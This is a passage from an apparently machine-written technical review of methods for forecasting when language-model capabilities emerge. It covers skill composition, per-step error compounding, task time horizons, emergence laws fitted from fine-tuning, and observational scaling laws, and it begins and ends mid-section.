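| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% | – | – | – |

GPT-4 scores close to the product, but with four or more skills it falls 5 to 9 percentage points short. GPT-3.5 scores above the product, which suggests that its misses cluster in the same texts. The scoring causes some of this clustering, because a text that was off topic, incoherent or too long counted as showing none of the skills.

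The larger departure is in the first column for GPT-4, where the success rate per skill drops from 96% to 84% as the list of skills grows. A forecaster who had measured the skills in pairs would have predicted that GPT-4 could combine six of them 78% of the time, but the actual rate was 29%. The product rule roughly describes GPT-4's results when the per-skill rates come from the composite task, but a forecaster doesn't have those rates in advance.

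Skill-Mix is a weak test of how the number of skills a model can combine grows with scale. Arora and Goyal expect this number to double when both parameters and data grow tenfold. Meta trained its LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same data, and their scores collapsed at two, three and three skills respectively. The point of collapse rose with model size, as expected, but less than doubled. Because only the parameters increased, this result doesn't directly test their prediction.

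Yu and colleagues have better evidence that models combine skills in new ways. In a harder version of their test, they removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the model's answer mentioned its name. GPT-4 still got full marks on 12% of five-skill tests and 8% of six-skill tests. They estimate that the training text could contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill combinations. For this estimate, they used a public web corpus in place of GPT-4's unpublished training data and assumed that skills occur independently in text.

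These models all date from 2023, but the Skill-Mix test is still in use. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (*Skill Neologisms*, 2026) added artificial words to a model's vocabulary and trained each one to improve one skill, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Words trained separately worked together on Skill-Mix. In this case the model could already combine skills and only needed better access to the individual ones.

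### Two-step questions

Naming the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set requires knowing that the play is set in Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on such questions and found that they often failed even when they correctly answered a separate question about each fact. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions on which a model fails in this way. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found the gap in newer models, on a wider range of tasks including translation and arithmetic.

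Small models from recent families also combine skills less reliably than the product rule predicts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. The models answered 19 or 20 of the single questions correctly at each step, so the product rule predicts 19 or 20 correct combined answers. They got between 11 and 14 right, depending on the model and the wording. When they failed, they typically stopped after the first step and gave its answer, such as "Denmark".

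Models may reach some of the correct answers without taking two steps. Asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could answer Paris simply because the tower is in Paris. Such shortcuts raise the composite score, so combining facts may reduce accuracy by more than the measured gap.

The difficulty seems to come from the order in which a network works. Text passes through the layers once for each new token. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact, here Denmark, but later layers fail to use it. *Composition Collapse* (2026) cites related work in which the model processed the second fact too late. If the network retrieves "Denmark" only after passing the layers that could retrieve its capital, it can't go back to them. Writing "Denmark" down solves this, because the word then passes through all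 the layers from the start.

The gap therefore matters most when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, which the strongest models have become much better at. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, without written reasoning, models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded half of the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts a later OpenAI model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with clear gains on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups.

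Using data up to April 2026, the same research team had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so GPT-6 Astra arrived years ahead of the trend. The new estimate is rough because the model got nearly everything right on the test suite. The estimate also doesn't show whether scale or a change in training caused the improvement.

### Long tasks made of easy steps

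A composite task can also repeat one easy skill many times. By the product rule, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ and never repairs a mistake completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

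At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, this tenfold gain would appear as an improvement of 0.9 percentage points. On a 100-step task, the success rate rises from 0.6% at 95% accuracy per step to 37% at 99% and 90% at 99.9%. Forecasting such a jump requires measuring error rates well below 1%.

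Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption behind the formula with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists words with a number for each. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

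To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns given to the model. Even with a fully correct record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy to some extent. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record, accuracy fell further, and even the largest models made more mistakes as the number of errors in the record rose.

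This second effect, in which one mistake makes later ones more likely, begins only after the first mistake, so it does not lower the chance of a flawless run. It concentrates mistakes in the same runs, so the share of flawless runs can exceed the product of the average accuracies at each turn. This clustering matters more on tasks that allow repairs, where a run can recover from one mistake but that mistake may lead to others. The shortfall in flawless runs comes from later steps being harder, even when every earlier step was correct.

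A step can also be harder from the start because it belongs to a longer task. In the single-author study *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model chains of 24 or 48 small calculations, each using the previous result. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

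The product rule predicts that the model would complete all 48 steps in about 76% of runs if both halves were as easy as the short task, but Zhao's figures imply that it did so in at most 22%. In another experiment, Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct value. The error rate returned to that of the short task, so the later steps were not harder in themselves. Most of the extra errors in the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. In a second model, longer lists explained about half of a larger drop.

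Zhao's models reasoned in writing, unlike those in Sinha and colleagues' first test, so written reasoning does not remove this problem. It does let models complete much longer tasks. When Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words at once and let them reason, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is far simpler than real work, where a model has many possible actions and more than one plan may succeed.

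### Time horizons and failure rates

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of more realistic tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The estimates come from more than a hundred software tasks.

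Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the product rule explains how success falls with length. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, and that any failure is final. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half of the time on one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time on two days' work. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this to be within the margin of error.

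People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes. The average may also be misleading because it mixes people of different ability.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the new evidence is an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, which one can write as

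$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{w}}.$$

With $w = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller $w$ it falls as a task goes on. Every model had a $w$ below 1. Ord gives a typical value of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At twice the 50% horizon, a $w$ of 0.6 gives a success rate of 35% instead of 25%, so agents do better on long tasks than the product rule predicts.

On short tasks, models do worse than a constant failure rate would predict, which matters to anyone who needs reliability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant failure rate would give it a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a $w$ of 0.6 would give less than 40 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99%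 horizons.

A success curve that falls slowly may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than agents recovering from mistakes. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% success rate per hour and half have 10%. The average success rate is then 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks. Although each task follows the product rule exactly, 41% is well above the 25% that the rule predicts from the one-hour average. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that the kinds of curves METR and Hamilton fit can't rule it out.

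Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing evidence. If agents failed at random, two attempts at one task would often end differently. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which every run had the same outcome in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent thus tends to solve a given task either every time or never. This fits a missing component skill better than a constant risk of random error.

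Zhao used such repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall as a task goes on. For several of the strongest models, the rates even seemed to rise. But the calculation assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiment with 24 and 48 steps shows how that assumption can fail. METR's data can't settle the question because they record only whether an agent finished each task.

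The strongest models of 2026 are difficult to place on these curves. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the suite were long enough for it to fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Models still did worse where success depends on judgment. When they were asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. We can learn little from the number of hours about which skill the models lack on such work.

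### Combining known skills without more pretraining

A model can start to combine its skills without more pretraining. The simplest way is to let it reason in writing, so that it can take one step at a time, as with the two-step questions. In Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers when it had to answer immediately. R1, a version of the same model trained to reason in writing, could add more than 100.

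Tools replace a model's weak component skills. A model that passes a sum to a calculator no longer has to do the arithmetic, so that factor in the product rises almost to 1. Running a program also reveals many of its errors, so the model can try to fix them. The model still has to choose the right tool and use the result correctly, and these become component skills of the new task.

Reinforcement learning changes the model by rewarding the combination of skills as a whole, but this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, that figure falls to 0.6%, and training has almost no successes to reinforce. A small difference in starting ability could therefore determine whether training produces a large jump or no change.

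In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose functions it already knows. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes its findings as in tension with theirs. In its experiments, models had to solve several algebra problems in a row and use each result in the next. Models that had seen two-part examples beforehand improved greatly on problems with three to five parts, but models that had practised only the separate parts did not improve at all. Their low initial success rate may explain this failure, though the study did not isolate that cause.

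*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models trained by reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem required two together. If the mistakes were independent, two skills at 69% would give a composite score of about 48%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that transfer works better in the other direction, as training on composite tasks also improves the individual skills.

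Training on composite problems can produce larger gains than using a larger model. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
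| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The smallest model trained on pairs beat the largest model trained on single problems, which is the opposite of what a forecast based on model size would have predicted.

How skills are combined matters as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, as in the game Countdown. The models learned to solve longer problems and to use arrangements of steps that they had not practised. They mastered calculations that split into two similar halves before those that formed one long chain, an order that counting component skills would not have revealed. Some chains remained difficult even when the depth was the same.

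Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect with very little data. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4,000 single-skill instructions and then added 500 that each combined two skills. Its score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions, rose from −22.75 to 23.91, on a scale where GPT-4o scores 59.3. Some of the gain may reflect a better style of answer, since another language model grades the answers. Still, a forecaster who tracked only pretraining loss would have had no reason to expect the jump.

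## Fine-tuning experiments that predict stronger models

On some tests, a weak model scores at chance when its prompt contains only a few examples, but does better after fine-tuning on a few hundred. Snell and colleagues built a forecasting method on this difference. The less task data a model needs to score above chance, the closer its developers should be to a model that can do the task without fine-tuning. The method requires no list of component skills, so a theory of skill composition has to improve on it to be useful to forecasters.

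### From fine-tuned scores to a forecast

The forecaster starts with several checkpoints of a small model, all of which score at chance when prompted, and then takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune each checkpoint separately on different amounts of task data, from the full training set down to the smallest subset that still lifts some checkpoints above chance.
2. For each amount of data, plot the scores against pretraining loss and fit a hinge, a line that bends upwards at the point of emergence $E$.
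3. Fit a curve, called the *emergence law*, that gives $E$ for any number of fine-tuning examples $D$.
4. Extend the curve down to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which is five for MMLU. The value of $E$ there is the forecast.

The emergence law is

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. More data raises $E$, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, can leave chance. Suppose that $k = 0.01$, $\alpha = 2$ and $C = 1.8$. The hinge then bends at a loss of 2.28 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, at 2.01 after 100, and at 1.83 with five examples in the prompt. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.95 would score at chance when prompted but a little above it after fine-tuning on 100 examples.

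Snell and colleagues fit the hinges and the law together, and give more weight to smaller amounts of fine-tuning data because these are closest to an ordinary prompt. All the checkpoints can come from one training run, which reduces the compute needed. Using a single run works only if models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size. In their experiments, models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters followed the same curve, both before and after fine-tuning.

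### A backtest on four benchmarks

The main test used OpenLLaMA, a family of models with public checkpoints. The law was fitted on six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, and the two larger models were used to find where the jump actually occurred. The tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

| Test | Forecast $E$ | 90% interval | Actual $E$ | Lead in compute | Refits that missed, out of 18 |
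|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times | 5 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times | 2 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times | 9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times | 10 |

All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the actual value, the margin that Snell and colleagues had set for success. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) That margin is generous, because 0.1 nats separates the 13-billion-parameter model from the 34-billion one in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. A forecast could therefore pass while being wrong about the required model size by a factor of 2.6. The actual errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.064 nats.

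The uncertainty intervals did less well. Two of the four 90% intervals missed the actual value, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the intervals were well calibrated and the tasks independent. The jump came later than the predicted range on MMLU and earlier on CoLA, and an early jump is the worse miss if the capability is dangerous. The width of the intervals also depends partly on a setting that the researchers had to tune to keep the calculation stable.

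To measure how far ahead the forecast worked, the researchers removed the latest checkpoints one by one until it failed. On MMLU, the first model to score above chance used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model used in the earliest successful forecast. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the forecast's error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The forecast's uncertainty did not reflect this error, since 95% of its probability lay at least 0.858 nats from the actual value.

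The last column of the table shows how often this kind of failure occurred. Snell and colleagues refitted the law 18 times for each task, leaving out some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning data, and 26 of the 72 refits missed by more than 0.1 nats. Some of these removals were severe, but a forecaster might make others by accident. For each amount of data, the researchers had drawn two random sets of fine-tuning examples. On CommonsenseQA, one set of draws gave an error of 0.035 nats and the other an error of 1.557, and a forecaster could not have known before the jump which to trust.

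This was a backtest, and the researchers compared several versions of the emergence law on the same four tasks. A version that used $D$ instead of its logarithm made worse forecasts. The actual values also come from a single training run at each size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some of the smallest Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others that differed only in their random seed did. Another run of the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model might have started to perform above chance at a somewhat different loss.

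The test covers only when a score rises above chance. Snell and colleagues chose the hinge function to locate that point, not to predict how scores rise afterwards, and the method fits the same slope to every hinge.

### A forecast that nobody could check

They also forecast how larger LLaMA 2 models, which did not exist, would perform on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. All the LLaMA 2 models they tested scored close to zero, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. They fine-tuned the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on parts of the APPS training set and predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to score above chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion.

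To check this, Meta would have had to train a much larger model on the same 2 trillion tokens of unpublished text. A larger model trained on other data would not be a conclusive test, because the point of emergence depends on the data. The experiment does show that fine-tuning moves the hinge on a harder task and in larger models. But a 325-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would take 4.6 times the compute of the 70-billion one, slightly more than the longest lead in the backtest.

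The interval also understates the forecast's uncertainty. The emergence law gives a loss, and converting that loss into a number of parameters requires a scaling law. Snell and colleagues fitted a scaling law with three constants to four losses read off a published graph, and the interval leaves out any error in that fit. An error of 0.1 nats would count as a success in the backtest, but by the same conversion it could put the jump anywhere from about 100 billion to more than a trillion parameters.

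### When loss stands for capability

The whole method treats pretraining loss as a measure of what a model can do. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints by changing one part of the training at a time. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the pretraining data greatly affected the relation between the two losses. Model size, context length and training algorithm settings hardly affected it, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, made little difference.

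Two of their models had the same average loss on five collections of text, 3.58, but very different losses on the correct answers to MMLU questions. Both were transformers with 417 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a loss of 2.24 on the MMLU answers, while the model trained on C4, a more general web collection, had a loss of 5.33. The C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations. A forecaster who knew only the average loss would have treated the two models as equals.

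OpenLLaMA has the same problem. Its two versions were trained on different data, so Snell and colleagues compared them by their loss on C4. The second version rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, while the first did not until its loss fell to 2.23. Using the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each version, they correctly predicted with the emergence law which version would rise above chance first. Developers could use the law this way to choose between datasets. But a forecaster can't apply a threshold from one dataset to a model trained on another, and developers often change their data from one generation of models to the next.

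Lourie and colleagues also rely on the link between loss and capability, but only for research that keeps the data fixed. Their experiments examine the step from model size to loss, which a forecaster needs to convert a loss threshold into a model size. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many combinations of learning rate and other settings. They could not estimate a reliable scaling law with 16 combinations per size, and although a scaling law was visible with 64, it extrapolated poorly.

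The smallest models were the most sensitive. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Giving every size the same light tuning therefore makes the small models look worse than they should, which distorts the curve. Careful tuning doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the floor on the loss, which mostly determines forecasts far from the data.

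Loss may also be a poor guide to how a model responds to fine-tuning, even when the data stay the same. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. After both were trained to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Longer pretraining had made the model's performance more sensitive to any change in its parameters. The OpenLLaMA checkpoints were trained on at most about 330 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 or more in this experiment, so the backtest probably avoided the problem. For a small model with very long pretraining, poor scores after fine-tuning could make a jump look further away than it is.

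### Fixing software

A 2025 extension, *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, applied the method to SWE-bench, where models must fix real problems reported in open-source software. This is much closer to an agent's work than a multiple-choice exam. The study fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on varying amounts of data and fitted an emergence law to each. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted laws matched the scores closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for LLaMA and 0.99 for Qwen.

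These figures measure how well a curve fits the fine-tuned models. The study's abstract reports no comparison of a forecast with a larger model's score, and says only that tracking smaller models "may allow" such predictions. The starting score of 5% was also already above chance, because random guessing almost never fixes a bug. The result shows that fine-tuning data has a regular effect on a complex task, but not that anyone could have foreseen the jump.

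### When the task combines many skills

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may do less for agents, which have to combine many skills, but some later evidence is more encouraging. *MindForge* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on records of a stronger model building whole programs. The model's average pass rate on ProgramBench, which tests this ability, rose from 38% to 50%, and it also improved on seven other software benchmarks that the training had not covered. So fine-tuning can improve performance on long tasks that combine many skills. However, the model already scored well above chance before fine-tuning, and it learned from a stronger one. A developer forecasting what the next frontier model can do has no stronger model to copy, and would need people to write the examples.

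Fine-tuning can also teach a model to combine more skills than its examples do. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on short texts that GPT-4 wrote for the Skill-Mix test, each using one to three skills. Afterwards, the models were better at combining four or five skills, including skills that did not appear in the fine-tuning texts.

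Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found much stricter limits. They gave Qwen3-8B three pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and asked for a program that performs it. Before fine-tuning, the model could not write programs of depth two, which apply one operation to the result of another. Ma and Anand then trained it on 450 single-operation programs and 100 of depth two.

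The results depended on whether those 100 examples required two operations. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, is the same as the single operation of rotating it 180 degrees. Other programs do need two operations, but a simpler program may also fit the three pairs of grids in the prompt. The table gives the share of new depth-two problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

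| Fine-tuning programs | Grids chosen to rule out simpler programs | Grids not chosen this way |
|---|---|---|
| Need two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Can be replaced by one operation | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The top left figure excludes one failed training run out of seven; including it gives 16.4%. In the emergence law, $D$ counts only the number of examples, but here the same number produced anything from almost no ability to a useful amount. As with the image model that kept drawing small triangles, a forecaster who chose the examples carelessly would have concluded that the ability was a long way off.

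With good examples, the score rose smoothly with the amount of data and reached 33.6% at 250 examples. Data mattered more than model size. With 100 examples, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 25.4%, less than the 8-billion-parameter model reached with 250. But training at one depth helped little at greater depths. After training on 250 depth-two examples, the model solved only 2.2% of depth-three problems. Adding 250 depth-three examples to the original mixture raised the depth-four score from 0.9% to 2.3%, and adding another 250 did not raise it further.

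The results may differ from Skill-Mix's because the skills are combined differently. A writer can put a metaphor in one sentence and an ironic remark in the next, while in a nested program each operation has to work on the output of the one before. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) draws a similar distinction. After reinforcement learning, its models could combine coding skills they had practised separately, unlike the models in *OMEGA*, which mostly failed to combine mathematical ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes this to the coding tasks only requiring models to merge existing pieces of a program, whereas the mathematics required new steps of reasoning. When a coding problem called for a new kind of solution, its models' scores stayed near zero too.

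Forecasters should therefore fine-tune on examples that have the same structure as the task. Training on the component skills, or on shorter combinations of them, can make a composite ability look further off than it is. Full examples of a long task are expensive, though, and developers may not want to create them for some dangerous tasks. Fitting the emergence law also requires fine-tuning on several different amounts of these examples.

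### Teaching or bringing out

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would also have produced, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use when prompted. In their experiments on MMLU, removing the five examples from the prompt did not meaningfully move the point of emergence. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. But LoRA, restricted to the simplest possible update to each parameter matrix it changes, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning did. Some change to the parameters therefore seems necessary, but a very limited one is enough.

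*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters and recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%. This is too few parameters to hold much new knowledge, so most of the ability was presumably in the model already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on the $i$th training example just before it trains on that example, and let $L_{\text{test}}$ be the finished model's average loss on new examples. The *excess description length* after $n$ examples is

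$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

Excess description length measures how much useful information a model took from the training data. Suppose two models start by guessing at random among four answers, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first model drops to 0.2 bits after 10 examples, its excess description length is 18 bits. If the second improves at a steady rate throughout, its figure is about 900 bits. The two have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed far less information from the data. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that, across several families of models and types of task, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. In many cases, a single example was enough to bring out much of an existing ability.

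A forecaster could calculate this figure from the same fine-tuning runs that the emergence law uses, and it might help explain the jump on MMLU. If models mainly lack the multiple-choice format, as Zhao and colleagues argue, fine-tuning should teach it quickly and with little information. Donoway and colleagues show in a toy model that learning a format produces an early burst of progress that differs from learning the ability itself. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the emergence law would be predicting when models learn the format.

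Ma and Anand's experiment looks more like teaching a new ability than revealing a hidden one. A model trained only on single operations found no correct program for any of 500 depth-two problems, even with 512 attempts at each. This does not prove that the model lacked the ability, since a hidden ability can produce the same failures before fine-tuning.

The difference also affects what a forecast means. If fine-tuning taught the ability, the emergence law estimates when a stronger model will acquire it. If fine-tuning only brought out an ability the weaker model already had, the law estimates when a prompt will be enough to use it, and anyone able to fine-tune the weaker model could use it before then.

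## Backtests of trends fitted to benchmark scores

To use the emergence law, a forecaster needs a model's checkpoints, their pretraining loss and many fine-tuning runs. For most frontier models, only the developer has these. Benchmark scores are usually public, and an *observational scaling law* uses them to fit one trend across many released models instead of training new ones. This takes very little compute, and new models come out often enough that forecasters can soon check their predictions.

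### From standard tests to a harder task

The simplest trend plots a task score against training compute. Within one family of models, this gives only three to five points. Combining families gives more points, but they don't line up, because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by first placing about 100 public models on a common scale of ability. Their method has three steps:

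1. Summarise each model's scores on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues collected results for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest, so a few weighted sums of the scores, called principal components, capture nearly all the differences between models. The first component, a kind of average, accounts for almost 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.
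2. Link the components to compute within each family. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the first component follows a straight line with an $R^2$ above 0.9.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that turns the components into a score on the task of interest.

As formulas, the last two steps are

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha),$$

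where $S$ is the list of a model's three components, $C$ its training compute and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability. All families share $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

The sigmoid can produce an apparent jump. Suppose that $\beta \cdot S + \alpha$ is −4 for the smallest model in a family and rises by 2 with each tenfold increase in compute. Four models, each using ten times the compute of the one before, would then score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. A developer who skipped the second size would see the score rise from 2% to 50%. Ruan and colleagues suspect that some published jumps looked more abrupt than they were because the early plots had very few models spread over many orders of magnitude.

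### Results on held-out models

For their main backtest, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and held out 30 models that used more. They tested four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The curves predicted the held-out models' scores well, while trends based on compute alone had much larger errors.

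Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly 450 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 7B. The predictions held up, which is better evidence than the backtest because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet.

There is less evidence for agents. Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. They fitted it to weaker models and held out the top 10%, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other. The formula predicted the held-out scores accurately and gave a lot of weight to programming ability.

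In all of these backtests, the components of a held-out model came from its own scores on the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its exam results, which they could do only because GPT-4 had already been trained. Forecasting the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet requires estimating its components from the planned compute. That estimate works only if the developer keeps to the model family's training recipe, and the held-out results don't include the estimate's error.

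Sloth (short for "skills scaling laws"), a related method that Polo and others proposed in December 2024, includes this step. It describes a model by a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, which grow with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Each model family has its own efficiency, but the method estimates the rest of the relationship from other families, so a forecaster doesn't need data on many models from a new family.

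These "skills" are statistical summaries of which test scores rise together, not component skills that can be tested alone. Both Sloth and the formula of Ruan and colleagues also add abilities together inside a curve, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, if a task's score is $\sigma(-4 + 4a + 4b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two skills measured from 0 to 1, a model with one perfect skill and none of the other would score 50%, whereas the product rule gives it zero. If all skills improve together from one model to the next, the two approaches may fit past scores equally well. They disagree most about a model in which one skill lags behind.

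### Fitting only the models below the threshold

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, object that forecasters who fit sigmoids usually include models already past the point of emergence. This partly applies to Ruan and colleagues, who describe some of the models they used to make their forecasts as slightly above random. On the arithmetic tasks, their usual compute cutoff included so many near-perfect models that the prediction became trivial, so they had to lower the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value.

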